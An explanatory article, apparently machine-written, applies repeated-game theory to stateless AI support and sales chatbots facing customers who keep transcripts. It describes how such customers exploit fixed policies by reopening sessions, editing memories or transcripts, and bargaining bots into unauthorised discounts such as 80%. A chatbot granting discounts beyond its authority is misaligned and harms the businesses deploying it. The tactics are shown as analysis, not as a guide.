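# Stateless AI Models in Repeated Games Against Opponents Who Keep Records

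## Repeated games and why they depend on memory

A repeated game is a mathematical model of a lasting relationship, in which two parties face the same choice again and again and each can base its next choice on what happened before. It can describe a shopkeeper and a regular customer, or a bank and a borrower. Many AI models are now in the same position, since they deal with the same people, firms and software agents day after day. But the model often starts each session with no record of earlier ones, while the other side can keep a full transcript.

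Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's support chat every day. On Monday she reports that a parcel arrived damaged, and the model gives her a voucher. On Tuesday she reports another damaged parcel. The model has no access to Monday's conversation, so it treats her as a new customer. She has Monday's transcript and knows which wording got the voucher and which got a request for photographs. If she kept reporting damaged parcels, a human clerk would start to get suspicious by Thursday, but the model would still treat her as a new customer each day.

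Shops already use such models, and customers bargain with them over prices. Fortune (2024) reported that a London software engineer used Nibble, a haggling chatbot from a British startup, to bring the price of a mattress down from 940 pounds to 870. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer of a small UK business who reportedly spent an hour pushing its chatbot to raise a discount, which reached 80% on an order worth thousands of pounds. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, and the order did not go through. Both customers bargained in a single sitting, but one who returns daily can spread an hour of bargaining over a month and take notes.

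A *counterpart* is a person, firm or agent that meets the model repeatedly and keeps records, as the customer does. The shop runs a *stateless deployment*, in which each run of the model receives no information about earlier sessions.

### Two stage games

The *stage game* is the single interaction that the parties repeat. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Here, one support session counts as one round, however many messages it takes.

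In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The shop might cooperate by settling claims promptly and without fuss, and the customer by making only honest claims. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore each player's *best response*, the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other does. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. When the game is played once, its only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. *Pure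 Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) adds a condition that these payoffs also meet: a player gets more from two rounds of mutual cooperation (3 + 3) than from one round of exploiting the other and one of being exploited (5 + 0). Otherwise, the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

In the trust game, the *truster* first decides whether to rely on the *trustee*, who then either honours or exploits that reliance.

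| | Trustee honours | Trustee exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Truster trusts** | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Truster declines** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This form of the game comes from Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), *Community Enforcement of Trust*, which leaves the truster's loss and the trustee's extra gain as variables. The table sets them to 1 and 0.5. The paper also includes a small chance that the trustee fails through bad luck, which the table leaves out. Bhaskar and Thomas describe the players as a buyer who places an order and a seller who decides how carefully to fill it, or as a lender and a borrower. In the support chat, when the model refunds a customer on her word, the model is the truster and the customer is the trustee.

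The trust game also goes badly when it is played only once. A trustee who has been trusted gets 1.5 from exploiting and 1 from honouring, so the truster expects exploitation and declines to trust, and both get 0. But as Bhaskar and Thomas point out, when both players expect trust to be given and honoured, only the trustee gains by deviating. The truster does best by trusting a trustworthy partner, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting even against a partner who is sure to cooperate.

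### Strategies over many rounds

Repeating a game creates a *history*, the list of what both players did in every earlier round. A *strategy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players cooperated, then one defected, then both defected. A strategy must specify what its player does in round four after that sequence and after each of the other 63 that three rounds can produce.

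A *stationary strategy* ignores the history of play. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) defines it, for games whose circumstances change between rounds, as a strategy that depends only on the current circumstances. In a repeated game the circumstances never change, so a stationary player uses the same action, or the same odds of each action, in every round. "Always defect" and "cooperate with probability 0.7" are stationary, but "do whatever the other side did last time" is not, because it depends on the previous round.

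Players also need a way to compare a gain today with a loss next week. The *discount factor*, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on then has the average value

(1 − d)(u₀ + d·u₁ + d²·u₂ + …)

where the factor (1 − d) puts the result back on the scale of a single round, so that 3 in every round for ever averages to 3. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, note a second reading that suits the shop better. There *d* is the probability that another round takes place at all, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d). A customer who is 90% likely to return after each visit will make ten visits on average. Patience and the likelihood of meeting again enter the mathematics in the same way.

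### Grim trigger

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma remember everything and play *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other side defects once, then defecting forever. If neither has defected yet, does either want to?

A player who goes on cooperating gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 in this round. From the next round on the other side defects for ever, and the best response to that is to defect too, for 1 a round. This round carries weight (1 − d) in the average and all later rounds together carry weight d, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

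3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + 1·d

The right-hand side, the defector's average payoff, is 5 − 4d, so the condition holds when d is at least 1/2. Waiting a few rounds before defecting changes nothing, because the player faces the same comparison whenever they defect. When d is 0.9, the defector averages 1.4, less than half the payoff from cooperating. When d is 0.25, the defector averages 4, and cooperation collapses. Govaert and Cao interpret the threshold of 1/2 to mean that the players must expect at least two rounds.

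The threshold for the discount factor rises with the payoff for defecting alone. When Jackson and colleagues raise that payoff from 5 to 10 and leave the others unchanged, the threshold climbs to 7/9, or four and a half expected rounds. No other punishment would lower either threshold. A player can always secure 1 a round by defecting, so no threat can hold a defector below that, and grim trigger already holds the defector to 1.

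The same reasoning works in the trust game. Suppose the truster relies on the trustee until the trustee exploits her once, and then declines forever. Honouring gives the trustee 1 a round. Exploiting gives 1.5 now and 0 afterwards, an average of 1.5(1 − d), so honouring is better when d is at least 1/3. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, give a formula that covers both games. If M is the most a player can gain in one round by deviating, and m is what the player loses in each later round of punishment, then d must be at least M/(M + m). M and m are both 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and for the trustee they are 0.5 and 1. The truster has nothing to gain by deviating, and she does all the punishing.

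### Threats that a player would carry out

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Game theorists call a punishment *credible* when the punisher would still want to carry it out once the time came. To test this formally, they check whether the players' strategies are best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed those strategies. Strategies that pass form a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium.

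Grim trigger fails this test if each player punishes only the other's defections, as *Repeated games Lecture 10* (University of Helsinki, 2005) shows. Suppose Ann defects by mistake in round five. Bob's rule requires him to defect from round six on. Ann's rule depends only on Bob's record, which is still clean, so it requires her to cooperate in round six. She would get 0 by cooperating against a defector and 1 by defecting, so she would not follow the rule. The strategy passes the test if each player defects forever after a defection by *anyone*, including herself. Both players then defect after a mistake, and each one's defection is the best response to the other's. The threshold calculation stays the same.

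The repaired rule requires more memory than it may seem to, because each player must know both what the other did and what she did herself.

Bhaskar and Thomas also require an equilibrium to be *purifiable*, meaning that it survives when small, private random shocks disturb every player's payoffs. For example, a seller's cost of doing a job well may vary slightly from day to day, and only the seller knows by how much. The requirement removes equilibria in which a player is exactly indifferent between two actions and chooses between them based on the past, because with a shock the player would choose based on the shock instead. Repaired grim trigger does not rely on indifference when d is above 1/2, since after every history each player strictly prefers the action that the rule prescribes. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that this kind of strict preference is enough for purifiability in their own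 setting.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports one good outcome, while the *folk theorem* is a general result that covers far more than mutual cooperation. Its best-known version appears in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The theorem uses each player's floor, which is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them when they respond as well as possible. The floor is 1 for both players in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for both in the trust game. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in a two-player game, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the stage game can generate and that give each player more than their floor arise in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

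The folk theorem allows unequal outcomes as well as equal ones. Two patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can settle on 3 each. They can also agree to both cooperate in odd rounds and let one player defect while the other cooperates in even rounds, which gives the defector an average of about 4 per round and the other player about 1.5. The exploited player accepts this because 1.5 is still better than the 1 per round that follows a breakdown. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows what memory and patience make possible, but it doesn't guarantee that two players will cooperate.

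It also requires patient players and a game with no known last round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players defect in that round because nobody can be punished afterward. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. A daily customer meets both conditions, since she cares about next week's vouchers and no one has set a date for her last visit.

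The third condition, that both sides observe the past, is the one at issue in a stateless deployment. Lecture notes from UC San Diego include it in the standard model, in which all players see each period's actions when it ends. Jackson and colleagues list "some (fast enough) observation about how others behave" among the theorem's key ingredients. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) attribute the multitude of equilibria to the players' ability to condition their behaviour on the past in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*.

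Repeated-game results do not require players to have total recall. Fudenberg and Maskin show that players need to see only each other's actions, not the probabilities used to choose them. Barlo and colleagues show that patient players who remember only a finite number of recent rounds can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs above the floor (measured without randomised punishments). The strategies become intricate, because players with short memories must include special sequences of actions that let each of them tell from the last few rounds whether someone has deviated. Both players still remember something in all of these results.

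### One-sided monitoring

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) uses the term "monitoring structure" for the rules that determine what each player observes about past play. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) describes the two extremes. Under perfect monitoring, a player learns every action anyone has taken. Under trivial monitoring, the player receives the same signal after every history and so learns nothing.

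Under *one-sided monitoring*, one player observes past play and the other does not. Here the customer has perfect or near-perfect monitoring, and the support model has trivial monitoring. A player with trivial monitoring cannot choose different actions for different histories, because every history looks the same to it. If it also cannot tell which round it is in, it can only play stationary strategies. This rules out both versions of grim trigger and any other rule that begins with "if the customer has ever". Wang and Lin find that always defecting is a best response in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against such a player, whose odds of cooperating do not depend on the previous outcome.

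A player without memory may therefore be unable to deter anything, because it cannot treat a counterpart who cheated yesterday differently from one who never has. The other side's record, however complete, may not be enough to sustain cooperation.

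## Establishing what an instance can see and who keeps the record

Whether the shop's support model can only play a stationary strategy depends on the text it receives at the start of a session, which varies considerably between deployments. An *instance* is one run of a model, from the start of a session to its end. The *policy* is the fixed rule that all instances share. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its standing instructions, such as the shop's guidance on when to offer a voucher. A customer who writes on Monday and again on Tuesday deals with two instances of the same policy.

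### Why a language model starts from nothing

A language model takes in a text, computes probabilities for the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The weights stay the same throughout. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest viewing such a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Monday's conversation can therefore affect Tuesday's reply only if Tuesday's prompt includes something from it.

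Let *h* be everything that has happened between the customer and the shop, and *s(h)* be whatever the deployment puts into the prompt about it. If two histories produce the same *s(h)*, the policy chooses each action with the same probability after both. In a stateless deployment *s(h)* is always empty, so the policy can only play a stationary strategy. If *s(h)* can take two values, the policy can have two sets of probabilities, which is enough for grim trigger in the trust game. The deployment needs one flag, "this customer has exploited us before", and the policy trusts while the flag is off and declines once it is on. In the prisoner's dilemma the flag has to switch on when either side defects.

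The prompt also contains the customer's message for that day, but she chooses it and it belongs to the current round. If she sends exactly the same message on Tuesday as on Monday, each possible reply is as likely as it was before, though she may get a different one because the reply is drawn at random. The odds change for every customer at once when the developer releases new weights or the shop rewrites its instructions.

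### Interfaces for developers

A firm's software reaches a model through an *API*, a channel for sending requests and receiving replies. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the company's Claude models, the interface is stateless and the caller sends the full conversation every time. When a customer sends her tenth message, the request also carries the previous nine and all the replies. The model appears to remember the chat because the firm's software sends the transcript again. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, work around this in a simulation of agents that play the prisoner's dilemma. They write the relevant history into the prompt at every step, except when the memory length is zero.

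By late 2026 the large developers also offered to store the conversation themselves. OpenAI gives a stored conversation a lasting identifier that a firm can reuse across sessions and devices. Google's *Interactions API*, generally available since June 2026, stores conversations by default. In Google's example, a user says his name is Phil and then asks what his name is. The second request includes the identifier of the first, and the server fetches the history. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it can't be used for a customer who returns the next day.

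These services change where the transcript is stored, but the model remains stateless. OpenAI bills all earlier input in a chain of responses as new input because the model has to process it again. Google carries over only the inputs and outputs, so developers have to resend the standing instructions with each request. A developer who forgets changes the policy partway through a conversation.

The instance also has to receive the right history. If the shop's website opens a new conversation whenever the customer clicks "new chat", she can click it on Tuesday and the instance won't see what she said on Monday, even though the transcript is still on the server.

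### Consumer memory

The consumer apps do carry information between sessions, and there the counterpart is the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the app can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It does not retain every detail, and it searches the history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's description does not guarantee that a user's past bad conduct will come up when it matters.

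Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, while an owner has to turn it on for Team and Enterprise plans. Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, and paying users can also ask it to search old conversations. Each project has its own memory, so an instance in one project gets no notes on what the user did in another. Claude never saves certain facts, such as criminal history, even on request.

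Google's Gemini has also used past chats since 2025, at first for subscribers. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the memory setting as on by default in the UK.

Memory of this kind is selective. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own figures for ChatGPT's factual recall: 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The company was not testing whether the model remembers defections, but it is easy to work out what gaps would do to grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the record catches a defection with probability *q* and otherwise shows a clean history. A customer who defects once gets 5 now, and afterwards 1 a round if the record caught her and 3 a round if it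 did not. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d·(q·1 + (1 − q)·3)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + q). With a perfect record the threshold is 1/2, as before. If the record catches four defections in five, it rises to 5/9, and if it catches half, to 2/3. So a patchy record can still support a threat against a patient customer. At q = 0 the threshold is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach, and that is the stateless case.

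### Agents that keep notes

Agents, meaning models that carry out longer tasks with tools, often keep notes in files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model checks a folder of notes before it starts a task and writes down what it learns. The model requests these operations, and the deployer's software carries them out in storage the deployer controls. The deployer can map the folder onto a separate directory for each user. If the shop does this, an instance can look up what a customer has claimed before. An instance that reads one folder shared by all customers may find the refund rules but nothing that ties a past claim to the person now asking. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced a public beta in which the notes stay on the developer's platform.

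Coding agents work in a similar way, except that the counterpart can hold the notes. Each session of Claude Code, a programming agent, begins fresh, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The software then loads human-written instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes. By default, those notes are stored on the user's computer.

### Three parties that may remember

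The question "does the AI remember?" conflates the instance, the company behind it and the counterpart. The company may be two firms, the *developer* that trained the model and the *deployer* that uses it, such as the shop.

AI companies usually keep extensive records. OpenAI saves API responses for 30 days by default and shows them to the deployer in a log. Google keeps them for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. Deployers can turn off storage with either company. Claude's incognito chats aren't saved to Claude's memory or the user's chat history, but Anthropic retains them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic also includes these chats in the organisation's data exports.

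So a company can hold complete logs that its policy has no access to. Suppose the shop uses Google's paid tier and the customer has collected twenty vouchers in twenty days. A manager who opens the log can count them, but the instance that answers the customer on day 21 and decides about voucher 21 cannot open it. The shop therefore has near-perfect monitoring of the customer's messages, but its policy does not.

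The shop can act on its log in other ways, such as banning her account or training a new model, but those responses come from outside the policy and take longer. Training is also not automatic, since OpenAI does not train on API data without the customer firm's explicit consent.

The logs also expire unless the shop copies them, so a customer who claims every 60 days never has two claims inside a 55-day window. She can keep her own transcripts as long as she likes. The logs record what she wrote and what the shop paid, which is not enough to determine whether the parcel was damaged.

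### A checklist for a real deployment

The most reliable way to find out what an instance sees is to print the full prompts for two consecutive sessions with the same counterpart and compare them. Five questions cover most of what this comparison can show, and each yes answer enlarges the set of strategies the policy can play.

1. Does the instance see who the counterpart is? An account name allows different odds for different customers. It does not allow a response to their conduct unless a record is attached to the name.
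2. Does it see the date? The policy can then be stricter in December than in June, whatever the customer has done, and she can time her claims accordingly.
3. Does it see a round number, such as "this customer's fourteenth session"? It can then trust for ten sessions and ask for photographs from the eleventh, again regardless of her conduct.
4. Does it see a summary, a score or a flag that depends on what happened earlier? This is the step that makes reward and punishment possible.
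5. Does it see text that the counterpart supplied, such as a pasted transcript or an edited memory? The policy can respond to that text, but the counterpart decides what it contains.

In the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, an agent with a memory length of zero gets no interaction history, but its prompt contains its own cumulative score and the current move of every neighbour. It can therefore copy a neighbour's last move, which a stationary player could not do.

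The table applies the questions to common deployments. It assumes that nobody has added anything to the prompt beyond what the left-hand column names.

| Deployment | What the instance sees about the past | Who holds the record | Strategies that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain API call, new conversation each session | Nothing | Counterpart; the company, in logs | Stationary only |
| The same, with date or round number | Nothing about conduct | Counterpart; the company, in logs | Odds that change over time but not with conduct |
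| Stored conversation, continued across sessions | Earlier turns of that conversation | Developer's server; counterpart | Conditional, including grim trigger, until someone starts a new conversation |
| Consumer app with memory on | Selected details from past chats | Developer; counterpart, who can edit what the app remembers | Conditional on what the memory brings up and the user leaves in |
| Incognito chat in Claude | Nothing | Developer, for a limited time; counterpart | Stationary only |
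| Agent with a notes folder for each counterpart | Whatever earlier instances wrote down | Deployer; counterpart keeps her own | Conditional, including grim trigger if the notes record defections |
| Coding agent with notes on the user's computer | The opening part of the notes, and instruction files | The user | Conditional on notes that the user can rewrite |

### Two common misjudgements

People often mistake memory within a session for memory across sessions. Suppose a tester lies to the support model in her third message, admits it in her fifth, and finds the model wary for the rest of the chat. She concludes that it punishes dishonest customers, but the wariness ends with the session. To test whether a lie affects later sessions, she would have to lie in one session, open another from the same account, and compare the replies with those given to a customer who has never written before.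 She would also need to repeat the test many times, because the replies are partly random. Similarly, when researchers paste every earlier round of a laboratory game into the prompt, they are measuring a player that has a memory.

Even within one session, a model can lose part of the history. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and Anthropic offers a feature that replaces a long conversation with a summary as it nears that limit. The summary may omit a defection from early in a long negotiation.

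The other mistake is to treat an editable history as reliable. Developers may write some of Claude's earlier turns themselves when they send a request to the Anthropic API. There are good reasons to do this, but the instance receives an invented turn in the same form as a real one. If the shop's web page kept the transcript in the customer's browser and sent it back with each message, she could add a promise of an 80% discount that no instance made.

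Consumer AI products let users change what the model remembers about them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* presents this control as a benefit, since a correction to one short file applies to every later conversation. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can edit or delete saved information, and Google's *Make the switch* invites them to paste in a summary written by another company's app. Most people will use these controls to fix mistakes, but a user who wants to exploit the model can delete the entries that count against her, so a clean record is weak evidence of good conduct. An employer would have trouble detecting such deletions in Claude, because Anthropic does not log individual members' memory edits on Team and Enterprise plans.

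A customer can influence an agent's notes even if she cannot edit them, because much of what the agent writes down is what she told it. If an instance notes on Monday that her parcel arrived damaged, Tuesday's instance may read her claim as an established fact.

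## Calculating what a counterpart gains from a fixed policy

A stateless policy chooses each action with the same probability in every round, so one can calculate the most a counterpart can gain from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the calculation takes a few lines.

### The derivation

Suppose the shop's model cooperates with probability *p* in every round, whatever happened before. The customer may follow any strategy, so after a history *h* she cooperates with some probability *q(h)*. Neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so after *h* their choices are independent and both cooperate with probability *p·q(h)*.

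Now average over all the histories that could have come before round *t*. Since *p* is the same after each of them, the average chance of mutual cooperation is p·qₜ, where qₜ is the customer's average chance of cooperating in that round. The other three outcomes work in the same way. With the payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, the customer can expect

1 + 4p − qₜ − p·qₜ

in round *t*, and the shop can expect 1 + 4qₜ − p − p·qₜ. Each expression is a straight line in qₜ, so the average payoff over the whole relationship depends only on the average of the qₜ, weighted by the discount factor:

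Q = (1 − d)(q₀ + d·q₁ + d²·q₂ + …)

If the customer threw away her records and cooperated with probability *Q* in every round, both sides would get the same average payoffs as before.

Suppose d is 0.9 and the customer plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move, against a policy with p = 0.7. She cooperates in the first round and 70% of the time after that, so Q is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. Her average payoff is 2.56, the same as if she had cooperated at random 73% of the time. She would get 2.1 by always cooperating and 3.8 by always defecting.

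The customer's payoff falls as *Q* rises, whatever *p* is, so her best response is never to cooperate. This agrees with Wang and Lin's finding. She doesn't need records to play this strategy.

| Policy's chance of cooperating | Payoff per round to a customer who always defects | Payoff per round to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |

A policy that always cooperates gets 0 a round against a defector, who gets 5. If the shop could play tit-for-tat instead, it would get 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 0.9 when d is 0.9. The defector's average would drop from 5 to 1.4. An instance needs only a record of the customer's last move to play tit-for-tat.

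The trust game works similarly. If the policy refunds claims on the customer's word with probability *t*, and she exploits a fraction *e* of the refunds, she averages t(1 + 0.5e) a round and the shop averages t(1 − 2e). She does best by exploiting every refund (e = 1). If the policy always refunds, she then gains 1.5 a round and the shop loses 1. If it refunds half the time, the shop loses an average of 0.5 a round.

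### Press and Dyson's theorem on unequal memory

The derivation is the simplest case of a theorem about players with different amounts of memory. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) consider a player X, who knows only the recent history, and a player Y, who also knows the older history. They prove that for any strategy Y uses, there is a strategy using only the recent history that gives both players the same scores.

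The proof averages over the older history, which only Y remembers. Given the recent history, X's move does not depend on the older history, so the two players' moves are independent. For each recent history, one can therefore replace Y's strategy with its average odds across all the older histories that could have preceded it, without changing the frequency of any outcome. Press and Dyson write that, from X's side, Y's long memory is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator".

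In a stateless deployment, the two sides share no recent history, so Y's replacement strategy has nothing to depend on and reduces to a single set of odds, the *Q* above. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) adds a caveat to the general theorem, which is that Y's memory must be short compared with the number of rounds. The stateless case does not need this condition, because the calculation of *Q* works for any number of rounds and any discount factor.

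A support model usually has more than two actions because it can offer vouchers of many sizes. The derivation still holds with a list of probabilities in place of *p*. *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity* (Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin, 2016) uses the related result that, in games with any number of actions, a strategy that is a best response to itself when opponents can remember one round remains one when they can remember more.

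Press and Dyson conclude that the player with the shortest memory "in effect sets the rules of the game", but this helps only a player who remembers something, so a stateless model can't rely on it. Their player X remembers one round and chooses four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. They show that X can choose these probabilities to fix Y's average payoff at any level from 1 to 3, whatever Y does. X can also use an *extortionate* strategy, which makes X's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a fixed multiple of Y's. With probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, that multiple is 3. Y then does best by always cooperating, which gives Y about 1.91 a round and X about 3.73.

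A stateless policy has one probability of cooperating, p, where X has four. The customer can get 3p by always cooperating or 1 + 4p by always defecting, and the second is larger by at least 1. So the policy cannot fix her payoff at a single level or make cooperation her best response.

### What memory is still good for

The theorem compares two strategies that are already in place, so a counterpart may still gain from keeping records. She may be able to use them to find a better strategy, tell opponents apart or influence which policy the shop adopts next.

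Records help a counterpart find a good strategy when her best response depends on the policy's odds. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever the odds, so she can defect from the first day without studying the policy. In most bargaining and guessing games, she may need many rounds to work out which way the policy leans before she can choose well. The fixed mixture that matches the value of her strategy also depends on the policy she faces. Against p = 0.7, tit-for-tat was worth the same as cooperating 73% of the time, and against a policy that always defects, it is worth the same as cooperating 10% of the time. Tit-for-tat gives her the value of the matching mixture without knowing the policy in advance, whereas a counterpart without records would have to guess which mixture to play.

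Memory also helps when a player meets many different opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. They tested every pairing of 164 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, and strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in a game between two players. Some of the trained strategies evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. *The Art of War* cites a similar finding by Adami and Hintze that strategies like Press and Dyson's are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can be effective if a player can identify its opponents and adjust to their type. A record-keeping customer who shops at ten stores with ten different support models is in a similar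 position, because she can keep a separate file on each.

Finally, the policy may change. If the shop rewrites its instructions or the developer retrains the model after looking at how customers behave, a customer's conduct this month can affect the odds she faces next month. Press and Dyson's extortionate player likewise relies on an opponent who keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score.

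### Zero-sum games

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Players in a zero-sum game have no cooperation to sustain, so a stateless model can lose only by being predictable.

Suppose the model wants the two choices to differ and plays heads 60% of the time. A counterpart who knows this plays heads every round. She wins one unit in 60% of rounds and loses one in the other 40%, so the model loses 0.2 units a round on average. If the model plays 50/50, every strategy she could use averages 0. If the model plays heads with probability *p*, it loses an average of |2p − 1| units a round to a counterpart who knows *p*.

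Here the counterpart does need her records, because she has to find out that the model leans towards heads. About a hundred rounds would usually be enough, since a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses less than 3% of the time. After that, she doesn't need the records unless the policy changes.

Giving the model more memory would not necessarily help it. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet study repeated games between a fully rational player and one limited to a finite automaton, a machine whose next move depends on a fixed number of internal states. In a zero-sum game, the rational player has a strategy that drives the automaton's long-run payoff down to its floor, whichever automaton the weaker player picks. In some other games, the weaker player can turn its limits to its advantage. A stateless policy is like a one-state automaton that can also randomize.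 By playing 50/50 in matching pennies, it secures an average of 0 a round, the most any strategy can guarantee in that game. A stateless model can therefore protect itself fully in zero-sum games by choosing the right odds, provided that its developer or deployer can get it to play them.

### Retrying until the answer is good

The results so far assume that a player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each round, and that each round's payoff depends only on that round's moves. Press and Dyson state this condition in their proof. Haggling over a single purchase does not meet this condition, because the buyer sees several quotes and pays only one.

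Suppose the shop's model quotes a binding price in each fresh session, and that the price is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120. A buyer who asks once pays 100 on average. A buyer who opens *n* sessions and keeps the best quote pays on average

80 + 40/(n + 1)

The formula follows from the chance that every quote lies above a given level. A single quote exceeds 80 + 40x with probability 1 − x, so all *n* do with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1), the average position of the lowest quote within the range. The buyer therefore pays 88 on average with four sessions and 84 with nine. If the shop always quoted 100, it would earn the same average from people who ask once and lose nothing to her.

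Each additional session saves the buyer less. Going from nine sessions to ten saves her only 0.36, so a person who values her time will stop early. If she values the time for each session at 0.50, she should stop at the first quote below about 86.3. She then opens about six sessions on average and pays about 83.2 for the goods. A software agent might pay a cent per session, and it would stop at the first quote below about 80.9. It would open about 45 sessions on average and pay about 80.4 for the goods, almost the lowest price the model ever quotes.

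The buyer needs her transcripts to hold the shop to an earlier quote. If each quote lapses when its session closes, she has to accept or reject it on the spot, and four tries get her an average price of 90.3, compared with 88 when she can use the transcripts. That is still almost ten below the average price from asking once.

A customer can get around a refusal as easily as a high price by opening new sessions. If the model grants a doubtful refund in 30% of sessions, a customer who opens five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting it at least once.

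### Commercial cases

The reported cases below come close to retrying, but in none of them does one buyer open session after session and keep the best result. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that after the London engineer posted the 870-pound price he had agreed with the Nibble chatbot, other users tried to trick the bot into a very low price. According to one of Nibble's founders, this never worked. The users then competed for the best discount, and one reported a price of 862 pounds. The engineer expected people to start sharing guides to getting the best price, and he was unsure how the system would work for the seller.

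Buyers who pool their notes have more records than any one of them, but they can't claim each other's quotes. They learn which approach works, as in matching pennies, and then each buys separately. A buyer who already had a price of 870 would gain little by matching the best reported price of 862, because the difference is under 1% of the list price of 940.

Some sellers accept the loss. Digital Commerce 360 quotes Leslie, of the retailer Industry West, about shoppers who try to get a higher discount from its bot, Nibble. One wanted 20.6%, and Leslie was happy to give up the last 0.6 of a percentage point to gain the sale. Retrying costs such a seller little as long as the bot's lowest possible price still leaves a profit. Industry West's bot considered only the discount rate, and the firm wanted it to consider profit margins too.

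The calculation also depends on whether quotes are binding, and practice varies. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had offered without authority. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that BMW Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car but later honoured it. In the British case of the 80% discount, the customer first got the bot to agree to 25% and then bargained upward, according to the owner's account in Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to take him to the small claims court. Being able to cancel bad quotes limits what a customer can win by retrying, but the seller has to notice them first and may have to argue about each one.

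A buyer gains nothing from a record it doesn't act on. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents run a trading business and buy from suppliers who remember past deals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cited the price of 103.11 it had paid before but still agreed to pay 13.63 more.

### Losing the ability to take turns

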